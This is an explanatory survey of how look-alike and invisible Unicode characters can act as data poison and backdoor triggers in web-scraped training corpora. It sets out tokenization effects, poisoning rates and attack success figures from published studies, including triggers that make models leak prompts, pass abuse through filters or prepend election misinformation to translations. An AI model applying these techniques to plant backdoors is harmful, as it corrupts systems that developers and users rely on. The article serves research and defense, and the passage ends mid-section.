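# Look-alike and invisible characters as data poison, and backdoors in web-scraped training corpora

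## What look-alike characters, poisoned data and backdoors are

Large language models learn from text, most of which programs collect automatically from public web pages. A collection made this way is called a scraped corpus. Since anyone can publish a web page, an outsider can try to change what a model learns by putting text where the programs will find it. Security researchers call this data poisoning. One form of it gives the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular string, called the trigger. Poisoned text can be plainly readable, but it can also use characters that readers mistake for ordinary letters or cannot see.

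### Characters that look alike, and characters that do not show

Unicode, the standard for digital text, gives every character a number called a code point. Latin "a" has the code point U+0061, and Cyrillic "а", a letter of the Russian alphabet, has U+0430. The two look identical in most fonts, but they are stored differently. UTF-8, the usual way of writing code points as bytes, uses one to four bytes per character. It stores the Latin letter as the single byte 61 (in hexadecimal) and the Cyrillic letter as the two bytes D0 B0. *Data interference* (Di Cristofaro, 2025) puts UTF-8's share of websites at 98.3% as of July 2024. Software that opens a file converts bytes to code points and code points to abstract characters, and a font then supplies the shapes on the screen. Look-alike characters differ in their bytes, code points and abstract characters, and match only in the shape the font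 gives them.

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) illustrates this with the word "paypal". Replacing both a's with the Cyrillic letter leaves the word looking the same but increases the file from six bytes to eight. The word "scope" has a look-alike written entirely in Cyrillic letters. *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) shows four look-alikes for "e", including a letter of the Abkhaz alphabet and the "estimated" symbol from packaged goods. The blogger paultendo, in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, counts about 6,565 entries in the Consortium's list of such characters. Authors call them homoglyphs, homographs or confusables. How alike they look depends on the font, and some pairs don't involve a foreign alphabet, such as Di Cristofaro's example of the digit 1 and the small letter l in Times New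 Roman. Normalisation, which rewrites different encodings of the same character as one, doesn't merge the Latin and Cyrillic letters, because Unicode counts them as different characters.

Invisible characters have code points too, but normally are not visible on the screen. *BadNL* (2020) describes a framework for planting backdoors in text models. It lists the zero-width space (U+200B), the zero-width non-joiner (U+200C) and the zero-width joiner (U+200D) as characters for hiding information, along with old control codes such as the one that once rang a terminal's bell.

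Zero-width joiners and non-joiners have legitimate uses, so an invisible character in a corpus is not by itself a sign of an attack. The Unicode Consortium gives examples from Persian, where adding a zero-width non-joiner changes a word meaning "names of" into one meaning "a letter", and Sinhala, where "Sri Lanka" is written incorrectly without a zero-width joiner. Emoji also need invisible characters. The emoji of a woman juggling, with a medium skin tone, is a string of five code points, two of which show nothing on their own.

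### From a web page to a model

Few developers publish how they turn web pages into training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes this process for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI and gives document counts at most stages.

A web-scraped training corpus begins with a crawler, a program that visits web addresses and saves what it finds. Olmo 3's web text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled pages. It uses 104 releases up to the end of 2024, which total 252.6 billion documents. The archive holds many copies of the same page, partly because the crawler returns to sites it has already visited.

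Text extraction removes a page's code and menus and keeps the main text. Common Crawl offers ready-made text files as well as raw records, but *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which describes a Turkish model, extracts text from the raw records because the ready-made files still contain menu text. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), which describes a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, also extracts text from the raw records.

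The Olmo team filtered out about 85% of the collection, leaving 38.8 billion documents. It dropped pages that came from blocklisted addresses, were too short or too long, were full of symbols or repetition, or were not in English.

Deduplication removes repeated text. Exact copies made up 67% of what remained, and removing them left 12.8 billion documents. Removing near-copies left 9.8 billion, and removing repeated passages within documents left 9.7 billion. Combining several public corpora introduces duplicates again. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) draws on three collections that all derive from Common Crawl, and deduplication cut its pool by 11.6% of tokens, mostly by removing overlap between those three.

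The remaining documents form a pool from which the training set is drawn. The Olmo team scored each web document for quality, discarded those with low scores and repeated the best ones up to seven times. A document in the pool may therefore appear in training several times or not at all. Web pages made up 76% of the tokens in the final mix.

A tokenizer then splits the text into tokens, which are often shorter than a word. It may split an unusual character into several tokens or replace it with a generic "unknown" token.

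In pretraining, the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained in two much shorter runs on more carefully chosen data.

Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. The model learns from example answers, from pairs of better and worse answers, and from reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. The US standards institute NIST (2025) says in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that pretraining uses a large amount of low-quality data, while post-training uses a small amount of high-quality data.

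### What counts as a label

A label is the answer that a model is trained to give for an example. In a dataset for detecting abusive comments, the label is a class name such as "toxic". In a dataset of captioned images, it is the caption, and in a dataset of conversations, it is the assistant's reply. Pretraining also has labels, but nobody writes them separately, because the label at each position in a text is the next token.

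NIST has a separate category, clean-label poisoning, for attackers who can supply examples but cannot choose their labels. Someone who submits a file to a malware database has this limitation, because antivirus software decides whether the file counts as malicious. The author of a web page does not, because a model in pretraining learns to predict the rest of a sentence from its beginning, and the author wrote both parts.

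### What a poisoner may want

NIST defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying examples. The first known case, from 2006, targeted a system that learned to recognise computer worms.

The crudest poisoning attacks aim to make a model worse at everything. In 2008, researchers did this to a spam filter by training it on spam messages stuffed with words from legitimate mail. The filter learned to associate those words with spam and began to flag legitimate messages. This kind of damage usually shows up in ordinary performance figures, so a developer has a fair chance of noticing it.

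A poisoner may instead want the model to work well but express a particular opinion. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) added made-up chats to pretraining data. In each chat, an assistant preferred one product to its rival (such as HP printers to Epson printers) or got a factual comparison wrong. After post-training, the output of their model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) included the claim that Texas is slightly smaller than California. This attack has no trigger, so anyone who asks about the topic gets the slanted answer, and a benchmark with no questions on that topic will not reveal it.

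Backdoors are narrower than data poisoning in general. In 2017 Gu and colleagues put a small patch on some training images and relabeled those images as a class they had chosen. The classifier trained on them assigned any image with the patch to that class. The patch is the backdoor's trigger. In a text model the trigger is a string, and Zhang and colleagues trained models to respond to such a string with behaviors such as repeating a private prompt or complying with harmful requests.

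One of their backdoors, which they call a denial-of-service attack, makes the model answer in gibberish, but only after the trigger. This differs from general degradation because, without the trigger, the poisoned models' answers were indistinguishable from those of clean models on the measure that the researchers used. A developer who does not know the trigger could run the usual tests and find nothing wrong.

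These aims can overlap. NIST also describes targeted poisoning, which changes a model's output on a small number of chosen inputs, and a false belief about two US states could also count as this.

### Counting successes and counting poison

Researchers usually report how well a backdoor works as an attack success rate. Li and colleagues write it as

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{I}\big(M(x'_i) = y_t\big)$$

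where $x'_i$ is a test input with the trigger in it, $M$ is the poisoned model, $y_t$ is the output that the attacker wants, and $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 when the two match and 0 when they do not. If 190 out of 200 triggered inputs give the wanted output, the rate is 95%.

The number can mislead on its own. A model that answered everything with gibberish would score 100% on a gibberish backdoor, even though it was just broken. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds two checks in its experiments with a backdoor that switches the model from English to German. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the model stays in English. Near-trigger accuracy is the same share for inputs containing a string similar but not identical to the trigger.

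Papers also define a successful attack differently. For gibberish, both teams use perplexity, which is high when a text consists of improbable tokens, but their figures are not directly comparable. Zhang and colleagues count an answer as gibberish when its perplexity under a separate judge model exceeds 100. Souly and colleagues measure how much average perplexity rises when the trigger is present, and count a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

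The amount of poison is just as easy to misread. In their pretraining experiments, Souly and colleagues put the same 250 poisoned documents, with an average of 1,680 tokens each, into the training data of models of different sizes. Larger models trained on more clean text:

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Poisoned tokens | Poison rate (by tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
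| 600 million | 12 billion | 250 | 420,000 | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 250 | 420,000 | 0.00016% |

The attacker does the same amount of work in both rows, but the poison rate falls by a factor of more than twenty. A small percentage can also mean a great deal of work. Zhang and colleagues mostly poisoned 0.1% of tokens, which is a billion tokens for every trillion in the corpus, or roughly 600,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

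A poisoning rate can also be based on the number of examples. Li and colleagues report creating a backdoor in a question-answering model with 27 poisoned examples, equal to 0.029% of the 92,024 examples on which the model had already trained. They added the poison in a later update to the finished model, so the figure does not apply to pretraining a new one.

### Can a person see it, and can an outsider get it in?

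Two questions recur throughout this subject: whether a person can see the edit, and whether an outsider can get it into the corpus. People often mistake evidence on one for evidence on the other.

Look-alike and invisible characters mainly affect whether a person can see the edit. Li and colleagues describe an attacker who plants poisoned sentences on websites and waits for a crawler to collect them. In their experiments, however, they prepared the poisoned examples themselves, gave them the labels the attack required, and trained existing models on them. Their success rates of over 90% are good evidence that a model can learn from a change readers overlook. The experiments did not test whether a web page with such a change would survive extraction, filtering and deduplication.

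Souly and colleagues used poison that was easy to see. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. Anyone who opened one would have noticed, but nobody reads billions of documents one by one. The researchers placed the documents directly in the training data, so their experiment also leaves the route from the web untested, but it shows that conspicuous poison can work.

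Disguising an edit helps an attacker more where people review the text than on a page nobody reads. Volunteers check edits to Wikipedia, and developers often verify post-training data by hand, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

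## Working out what a look-alike edit changes in training

A language model receives token numbers, not letters, so replacing a character with a look-alike can change the model's training data even when the word looks the same. The tokenizer determines how the tokens change. Whether the change has a lasting effect on the model depends largely on how often the altered text appears in training.

### How one letter changes the tokens

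GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a convenient example because its tokenizer is public and other developers have reused it. The tokenizer uses byte-pair encoding. To build the vocabulary, a program starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols in a sample of text into a new symbol, until the vocabulary is large enough (50,257 tokens for GPT-2). Common words end up as single tokens. For example, the word "have", with the space before it, is token 423.

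The merges that build "have" need the byte 61, which stands for Latin "a". If someone replaces that letter with the Cyrillic one, the tokenizer finds the bytes D0 B0 there, and those merges no longer apply. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, list the tokens that result from this and similar edits:

| Word | Letters replaced | GPT-2 tokens | What the tokens stand for |
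|---|---|---|---|
| have | none | 423 | the whole word |
| have | a | 289, 16142, 303 | "h", Cyrillic а, "ve" |
| have | a, e | 289, 16142, 85, 16843 | "h", Cyrillic а, "v", Cyrillic е |
| a | a | 12466, 108 | a space with the byte D0, then the byte B0 |
| dream | a | 288, 260, 16142, 76 | "d", "re", Cyrillic а, "m" |

The word "a" is the oddest case. The tokenizer cuts the Cyrillic letter in half, and neither of the two tokens is a character.

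For each token, the model looks up a list of numbers called an embedding. Training adjusts the embedding of token 423 every time "have" appears, so it comes to represent the word well. The altered spelling doesn't use that embedding, so the model has to combine the embeddings of two English fragments and a letter that appears mostly in the Russian parts of its training data.

The prediction targets change too. Training lowers the model's loss, a penalty that is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. For "have" after "I", the loss is

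$$-\log p(423 \mid \text{I})$$

With the Cyrillic "a", it becomes

$$-\log p(289 \mid \text{I}) - \log p(16142 \mid \text{I}, 289) - \log p(303 \mid \text{I}, 289, 16142)$$

Training on the altered sentence therefore makes "h" a little more likely after "I", and the Cyrillic letter a little more likely after "h". It does not reinforce the ordinary word. The words that follow also have an unusual context, so the model learns to predict them from the fragments. One such edit in a corpus of trillions of tokens would make almost no difference.

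### Unknown tokens and byte-level tokenizers

*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 widely used tokenizers. Eleven of them, like GPT-2's, fall back on bytes when a character is not in their vocabulary. The tokenizer of Google's ByT5 model always uses bytes and never merges them into larger tokens, so replacing a letter with a look-alike changes only that letter's bytes.

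The tokenizer of mBERT, an older multilingual model, instead replaces what it cannot represent with an "unknown" token. For the Turkish word "ineğin" ("the cow's"), it produces a single unknown token, whereas GPT-2's tokenizer produces "ine", "ğ" and "in". The model cannot distinguish two words that both become "unknown", and can only guess from the context what stood there. With bytes, the pieces are rare, but the model can still tell them apart and, with enough examples, learn what they mean.

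According to *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021), a look-alike makes a word "unknown" in such a system only if the vocabulary has no token containing the look-alike. If there is such a token, the model uses its embedding, which was learned from fewer examples and probably works less well. A tokenizer built for many languages is likely to include the Cyrillic alphabet, so a Cyrillic letter will more often split a word into several tokens than make it unknown.

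Invisible characters also reach most models. Twelve of the 14 tokenizers keep zero-width characters, as tokens or, in ByT5's case, as three bytes each. The other two, those of mBERT and Meta's multilingual model XGLM, remove them or convert them to standard characters.

### Edits to the input of a finished model

Much of the evidence on look-alikes comes from attacks on models that are already trained. These attacks show how badly a model can handle the altered tokens, but they do not change the model.

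Boucher and colleagues tested eight systems, including commercial ones from Google and Microsoft. They replaced letters with look-alikes, inserted invisible characters, and used control characters that reorder or delete text on the screen. A search algorithm tried many positions for each edit and kept the most damaging ones. A single edit could significantly reduce the performance of vulnerable models. At the time, Google Translate turned "paypal" with a Cyrillic "a" into the Russian word for "dad". With up to five edits, the researchers could make a sentence-comparison model give the answer they chose in up to 80% of cases.

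Invisible characters had no effect on three of the models, which detected toxic comments, names and emotions. The researchers suspect that the tokenizers dropped the characters or that the training data had contained them. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) used the same method against a system that checks claims against evidence. The search often selected names and main verbs, the words that mattered most to the claim.

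These are worst cases, because an algorithm searched for the most harmful edit. Altıntaş and colleagues tested look-alikes without such a search. They trained 14 models of about a billion parameters that differed only in their tokenizers, and gave them easy multiple-choice questions (such as the capital of France) with and without look-alikes. Accuracy on the English questions fell by an average of 11% relative to the clean versions, which would take a model from 95% to about 85%.

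The drop was 13% with GPT-2's tokenizer, 6% with ByT5's, and 28% with that of Aya, a multilingual model from Cohere. The English set was built from only 40 questions, so the ranking of the tokenizers is only approximate. Still, unoptimised look-alikes seem to do limited harm to recent models.

### A controlled experiment in pretraining

The experiment by Wei and colleagues is the closest thing to a controlled test of what look-alikes do in pretraining. They wanted to give publishers a way to prove that a model had trained on their documents, and were not studying an attack. Their method was a data watermark, a random mark that the publisher puts in the text beforehand.

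The mark uses 28 substitutions for upper- and lower-case letters, all of them look-alikes that are drawn identically in two common fonts, Arial and Consolas. It comes in two versions. In the global version, a random draw determines whether each of the 28 letters is replaced everywhere in the collection, which allows 2²⁸, or about 268 million, different marks. The word-level version uses a separate draw for every distinct word, so "have" might get a Cyrillic "a" everywhere it appears while "dream" stays unchanged. A word has 2.5 replaceable letters on average, and a collection of 256 documents has about 118,000 distinct words, so there are roughly 295,000 yes-or-no choices.

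To use the test, a publisher

1. picks a secret random number, called a seed, which determines the choices;
2. publishes only the version of the documents made with that seed;
3. later measures a model's average loss on the published version (the researchers used the last 512 tokens);
4. does the same for many versions made with other seeds, which nobody has published.

A model that never trained on the published version has no reason to find it easier than the others. This is the null hypothesis. If $D$ is the collection, $\pi(D, r)$ the version made with seed $r$, $s$ the secret seed and $f$ the loss, the p-value is the share of other versions on which the model does better than on the published one:

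$$p = \Pr_{r}\big[f(\pi(D, r)) < f(\pi(D, s))\big]$$

The published version often had a lower loss than every alternative the researchers sampled, so they also reported a Z-score,

$$Z = \frac{f(\pi(D, s)) - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the loss on the other versions. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that the other versions have a mean loss of 5.00 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the published one has a loss of 4.80. Then Z is −4. A score of −2 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.05, and Wei and colleagues consider −4 extreme enough for most uses, even when someone runs many tests.

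This is a good experiment because all the versions have the same wording and differ only in their code points. If a model predicts the published version better than the others, training on the subject or on a clean copy from elsewhere can't explain the difference.

The researchers trained models with 70 million parameters for one pass over the first 100 million tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text for training language models, and averaged the results over five runs. The models picked up the look-alikes. The word-level mark gave stronger scores than the global one, which the researchers attributed to its greater randomness. The word-level mark was about as easy to detect as a random string of 20 characters added to the end of each document.

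### When several marks meet

Wei and colleagues also tested what happens when several publishers independently mark their own collections. Random strings hardly affected one another, but look-alike marks became weaker as their number grew.

For example, only the "a" and "e" in "have" are on the list of substitutions, so the word has four possible spellings. If ten publishers each pick one at random, the chance that a given spelling appears in none of their collections is (3/4)¹⁰, or about 6%. A model that trains on all ten collections will probably see every spelling. Training then lowers its loss on the unpublished versions too, so the published one no longer stands out.

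This is a drawback for a publisher, but it suggests that the model learns altered spellings word by word and can recognise them in a combination it has never seen. If a corpus already contains many look-alikes, for whatever reason, a new look-alike would be less surprising to the model.

### What happens at larger scale

Most of the scaling experiments in the paper use random strings, but an appendix repeats them with word-level look-alikes in 256 documents. The trends were similar, though the look-alike marks were generally weaker. Adding more clean text made the mark harder to detect in the 70-million-parameter model, but it remained strong in the 410-million-parameter model. Larger models memorise more from the same number of repetitions, so they may retain a mark that fades in a small model.

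Two other results come only from random strings. The strings became easier to detect as more documents carried them, but the gain was small beyond about 200 documents. Strings made of rare tokens were also easier to detect than strings of common ones, perhaps because rare tokens cause larger adjustments in training. Look-alikes break common words into rarer tokens, which might also make them easier to detect, but the researchers did not test this.

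The paper's best-known result is about hashes, long strings of digits and letters that programs compute from files. Some happened to be in the training data of BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters. The researchers could reliably detect hashes that occurred at least about 90 times, and one 128-character hash gave a very strong signal after only 12 occurrences. This is good evidence that a large model memorizes repeated random strings. The figure of 90 shouldn't be quoted for look-alikes, because BLOOM's developers did not plant any and the researchers did not look for them in that model.

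Even the look-alike results support only a narrow conclusion. Wei and colleagues measured loss, and a model can have a slightly lower loss on one spelling without ever writing a Cyrillic letter in an English answer. They put the marked documents straight into the training data, so they did not test whether the marks would survive the cleaning of a real corpus. Their models were also tiny by today's standards.

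### Watermarks since then

A developer who notices a mark made of look-alike characters can remove it. German, Antebi and colleagues (2025) make this criticism in *LexiMark* and propose a mark made of ordinary words, which leaves no odd characters to filter out. Their program picks the words in each sentence that are hardest to predict and replaces them with synonyms that are harder still. In their example, "quick" becomes "speedy" and "lazy" becomes "sluggish".

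They tested the method on seven open models with up to 8 billion parameters. To decide whether a model had trained on a text, they used existing tests based on how well the model predicts it. With the method, these tests were better at separating texts in the training data from other texts, scoring 2.5% to 25.7% higher on a standard measure than with earlier methods. Six marked samples were enough to show that a dataset had been in the training data, compared with about 40 unmarked ones. The mark also survived later instruction tuning, a form of post-training. However, these results come from additional training of finished models, where each document has far more influence than in pretraining.

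The synonym mark also shows that a publisher or an attacker can leave a trace in a model without using strange characters and without anyone noticing, so studying only look-alikes would miss some of these traces.

*Security and Detectability Analysis of Unicode Text Watermarking Methods* (Hellmeier, 2025) tests whether models notice such marks when they read them. Hellmeier hid the words "Secret Message" in a dummy text using ten methods, based on look-alike letters, unusual spaces or zero-width characters, and asked six models whether the text contained a watermark. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly every time. The weakest model, Teuken 7B, noticed only one of the ten. No model could recover the full message when told only which method he had used, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes could when he also gave them the program's source code.

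So a recent model may flag a text that looks clean to a person, which could be useful for checking a corpus. But Hellmeier used only one unmarked text for comparison, so his results are little evidence of how often a model would wrongly flag ordinary web pages. His experiments also involved no training.

### Associations that come with a script

In the experiments so far, a look-alike is mainly an unfamiliar piece of a word. But Greek and Korean letters also appear elsewhere in the training data, and a model may have learned something from those uses. *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2022) describes a case of this in two image generators of the time, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion.

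Given the prompt "A city in bright sunshine" with a Latin "A", DALL-E 2 produced cities in various architectural styles. With a Greek "A", which looks the same, it produced cities with traditional Greek architecture, and two of the four pictures resembled Athens. Replacing the "o" in "A photo of an actress" with a look-alike from another script changed the women's faces, clothes and jewellery to match the culture associated with that script.

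Nobody had poisoned these models. Both used a text encoder called CLIP, which turns a prompt into numbers that guide image generation. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned images from the internet. A caption with Greek letters is more likely than most to accompany a picture of something Greek, so the encoder could learn the connection from ordinary web data.

Struppek and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways. First, they added the difference between CLIP's numbers for Latin characters and for Korean or Arabic ones to the numbers for a normal English prompt. The images shifted towards the corresponding culture, although the prompt contained no unusual letters. Second, they measured whether characters from a script were closer than Latin characters to words connected with that script's culture. The association was significant for all five groups of characters tested, with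 effect sizes from 1.07 standard deviations (African) to 1.86 (Cyrillic).

When they repeated the second test on a version of CLIP trained on about a hundred languages, the effect disappeared, and none of the five associations was significant. This is probably because a letter that appears in only a few English captions is a strong clue to what the picture shows, but stops being one when it appears in millions of sentences on all kinds of subjects.

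One of their examples shows how much a character's effect depends on the training data. An "o" with a dot below it, which is used in Vietnamese and several African languages, made DALL-E 2 produce Vietnamese imagery and Stable Diffusion produce African imagery.

These models are now several generations old, and even in them the effect weakened in longer prompts. Regardless of those results, the same swapped letter can affect two models differently, so predicting its effect requires knowing what else in the corpus uses that letter. In a corpus with a lot of Russian, whatever the model learns from a few altered English words has to compete with what it learns about Cyrillic letters from the Russian text.

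### Look-alikes in label strings

In datasets that store labels as words, such as reviews marked "positive" or "negative", an edit can also change the label instead of the text. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 reviews, half of each kind, and 300 of the "positive" labels contain a Cyrillic "o". All 5,000 "positive" labels look the same on screen. The effect of the edit depends on the program that loads the data.

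- If it keeps only rows whose label exactly matches "positive" or "negative", it drops the 300. That leaves 4,700 positive and 5,000 negative reviews, so the positive share falls from 50% to 48.5%.
- If it makes a class for every distinct string, it creates three classes, with 5,000, 4,700 and 300 examples. The model learns to choose between two kinds of "positive" that mean the same thing, and a test with clean labels counts the rare kind as an error.
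- If the model writes out its label as text, the altered word becomes something it learns to write. It sees the Cyrillic spelling in 6% of positive examples and may reproduce it now and then.

The first outcome is harmless if the 300 reviews are a random selection, but they may not be. Suppose 600 of the reviews are about one brand of kettle, and the 300 altered labels are on the positive ones. After loading, every remaining review of that kettle is negative. The overall balance of labels has hardly changed, but the training data no longer contains any evidence that anyone liked the kettle. None of the remaining reviews has a wrong label, so someone reading through them will find no mistake.

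This example is invented. Boucher and colleagues mention poisoning training sets as a possible use of invisible edits, but did not test it and do not describe an attack on labels. The underlying mechanism is real, though, because programs that count words make the same kind of mistake. Di Cristofaro ran a short sentence containing emojis and a word in decorative letters through three text-analysis tools. A person would count seven distinct items in it, but the tools counted 9, 11 and 12.

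An accident is also plausible, for instance if an annotator switches between a Russian and an English keyboard. Either way, the label field is one of the few places where a look-alike is easy to catch, because a developer who lists the distinct strings and their counts will see three labels instead of two.

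## Judging whether look-alike characters can serve as a backdoor trigger

A single look-alike edit in a large corpus has almost no effect, so an attacker who wants a backdoor needs many examples that pair the same kind of edit with the same unusual answer. Researchers have built backdoors this way in text classifiers, translation systems and image generators. The backdoors had high success rates, but most of the models were small, and the researchers usually trained them on examples they had prepared themselves.

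### What a trigger needs

A good trigger is rare in clean data, gives the model different tokens from ordinary text, and does not catch a reader's eye.

A trigger works better when it is rare because clean examples that contain it teach the model the opposite of what the attacker wants. Suppose an attacker adds 87 abusive comments with a trigger and the label "non-toxic", but the trigger also occurs in 1,000 abusive comments with the correct label. Only 8% of the triggered comments then support the backdoor. *BadNL* tested verb tenses as triggers. The present perfect appears in 44% of the reviews in one dataset and 5.3% in another. Switching to it from a much rarer tense lowered the attack's success rate by about 10% in the first dataset and 0.5% in the second. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025), which tests models that describe program code in words, also reports that rarer tokens and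 longer triggers work better.

A backdoor trigger should be rare in clean text and hard for a reader to notice. Common words occur too often, and random strings look out of place. A word with a look-alike character meets both requirements. For example, "have" with a Cyrillic "a" looks like one of the most common words in English but almost never occurs in clean text. Its tokens also differ from those of the normal spelling, as long as nothing converts the letter back before training.

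Software can detect this disguise even when people miss it. Li and colleagues themselves call the countermeasure simple, because a spelling checker would flag the altered words, though it would also flag some deliberate uses of these characters, as in formulas. For systems that run this check, they designed a second attack that uses fluent sentences written by a language model as triggers.

### The training objective

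Li and colleagues write the goal of a backdoor attack as a sum of two losses, which training should make as small as possible:

$$\min_{M}\;\sum_{(x_i,\,y_i)\,\in\,D_{\text{clean}}}\ell\big(M(x_i),\,y_i\big)\;+\sum_{x_j\,\in\,D_{\text{poison}}}\ell\big(M(x_j\oplus\tau),\,y_t\big)$$

Here $M$ is the model, $\ell$ is the loss on one example, and $x_j\oplus\tau$ is a text with the trigger $\tau$ in it. Minimizing the first sum trains the model to give the right answer $y_i$ to each clean text, which keeps it useful so that nobody becomes suspicious. Minimizing the second creates the backdoor by training the model to give the attacker's answer $y_t$ to each triggered text.

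An attacker can do this without access to the training program, because a developer who trains on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples unknowingly minimises both sums.

The formula also shows why the tokens have to differ. Li and colleagues added their poisoned comments to the originals, so the training set could contain the same comment twice, once labelled "toxic" and once, with look-alikes, labelled "non-toxic". If the tokenizer turned the look-alikes back into normal letters, the two copies would be identical to the model. If $p$ is the probability it gives to "toxic", its loss on the pair would be

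$$-\log p-\log(1-p)$$

which is smallest at $p = 1/2$. The model could do no better than guess. When the tokens differ, it can get both copies right, and the easiest way is to learn that the unusual tokens mean "non-toxic".

### Li and colleagues' test on toxic comments

The main look-alike experiment used a public collection of 159,571 comments. Li and colleagues took all 16,225 toxic comments and the same number of harmless ones, which gave them 32,450 balanced examples, and kept a tenth for validation. They then fine-tuned BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to tell the two kinds apart. (Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset.)

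For the poison, they replaced one to five characters in toxic comments and labelled the results "non-toxic". An attacker with such a backdoor could post abuse that the filter lets through. At a poison rate of 3% of examples, or 876 comments, the attack success rate depended on how many characters they replaced and where:

| Characters replaced | Front of the comment | Middle | Rear |
|---|---|---|---|
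| 1 | 83.70% | 68.64% | 85.59% |
| 2 | 94.95% | 94.40% | 92.36% |
| 3 | 98.65% | 96.43% | 94.03% |
| 4 | 99.45% | 97.72% | 95.26% |
| 5 | 99.45% | 96.92% | 95.81% |

The poisoned classifier still worked normally on clean comments. Li and colleagues measured its AUC, the probability that it gives a random toxic comment a higher toxicity score than a random harmless one. The AUC stayed between 94.2% and 95.3%, compared with 94.8% without poison.

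The attack also needed few poisoned comments. Replacing three characters at the front of 87 comments (0.3%) gave a success rate of 97.91%, less than one percentage point below the rate with ten times as many poisoned comments. Generating the 87 comments took 0.6 seconds.

The table does not show how often an unpoisoned classifier would have made the same mistake. Boucher and colleagues found that look-alikes can mislead finished models that have no backdoor, so some of these successes may not have been caused by the poison. This effect probably explains only a small part of the result, because editing the first few letters of a comment usually leaves the insult intact.

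The larger problem is that the attack depends on controlling the labels. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker controls less than 3% of the training data and knows nothing about the model's design, but they also chose the label of every poisoned comment. If a developer collected the same comments from a forum and paid people to label them, the annotators would read ordinary abuse and mark it "toxic". The classifier would then learn to associate the trigger with toxicity. A good disguise would therefore work against the attacker, unless the attacker could also change the labels.

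### Which attack produced the other results

The paper's abstract also reports success rates of 95.1% for translation and 91.12% for question answering. It does not specify whether look-alikes or generated sentences produced each result, so readers can easily credit look-alikes with both.

The translation figure fits the generated sentences, which reached just over 95% with slightly less than 0.5% of the training pairs poisoned. Look-alikes did better, with a success rate that approached 100% on 1,000 test sentences. Li and colleagues fine-tuned an English-to-French system for one pass over its data with 0.05% of the pairs poisoned, or 20,421 out of about 40.8 million. They replaced the first three letters or digits of each poisoned sentence with look-alikes. The system translated each sentence correctly but put a false statement in front, saying that more information about the election was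 available on "our website".

When the researchers trained this backdoor with look-alikes at the start of the sentence, it responded mainly to look-alikes in that position. Three altered words gave a success rate of 99.8% at the start, 35.6% at random positions and 5.7% at the end.

Translation is also a more plausible target for an outsider than comment filtering, because someone who publishes a page in two languages writes both the sentence and its label, the translation.

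The question-answering result with 27 poisoned examples came from look-alikes. The smallest test with generated sentences used 50. In this question-answering task, the model has to find the answer to a question in a given passage. Li and colleagues replaced a few characters in the question and inserted an unrelated sentence into the passage, and the model returned that sentence as its answer. The backdoor therefore works only if the attacker can influence both the question and the passage.

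### Invisible characters as triggers

*BadNL* tested invisible characters placed inside words. The researchers identified 24 zero-width Unicode characters and 31 old control codes as possible triggers, leaving out one control code because some Python functions cannot read it. As with Li and colleagues' look-alikes, a zero-width character turned the word around it into an "unknown" token, and the model learned to connect that token with the attacker's label.

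With the trigger at the end of the text, the attack succeeded 99.9% of the time on IMDB film reviews, 99.3% on Amazon reviews and 100% on SST-5, a set of single sentences from reviews. The IMDB and Amazon classifiers used LSTMs, an older type of neural network, and the SST-5 classifier used BERT. These are the most quoted figures, but the researchers obtained them by adding a poisoned copy of every clean text. Half of the examples in each dataset were therefore poisoned, a share that no outsider could reach in a scraped corpus.

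In a separate test on SST-5, adding poisoned examples equal to 3% of the clean ones was enough for a success rate of at least 90%. The researchers also fine-tuned an English-to-German translation system on about 4.6 million sentence pairs. Invisible characters triggered the backdoor more than 90% of the time once the poison rate passed 0.6%, or about 27,000 pairs.

The attacker in *BadNL* decides how the poisoned dataset is made and which label each example gets, but doesn't control the training. This attacker is more like a dishonest data supplier than someone who posts on websites.

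### A look-alike that sets off a tampered image generator

The earlier study of Greek and Korean letters in image prompts had shown that a single letter could change a picture by accident. Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022), in *Rickrolling the Artist*, wanted to do it deliberately, and gave the attacker much more power by allowing changes to CLIP, the text encoder of Stable Diffusion. After they altered it, replacing one Latin letter in a prompt about boats on a lake with its Cyrillic look-alike produced pictures of the singer Rick Astley. The title refers to an internet prank that tricks people into watching one of his music videos.

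The method starts with two copies of the encoder. One, the teacher, stays as it is, and the other, the student, goes through further training:

1. For a clean prompt, the student should produce the same numbers as the teacher.
2. For a prompt with the trigger, the student should produce the numbers that the teacher gives for a different prompt, which the attacker has chosen.

The total loss has the same two parts as before:

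$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{utility}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{backdoor}}$$

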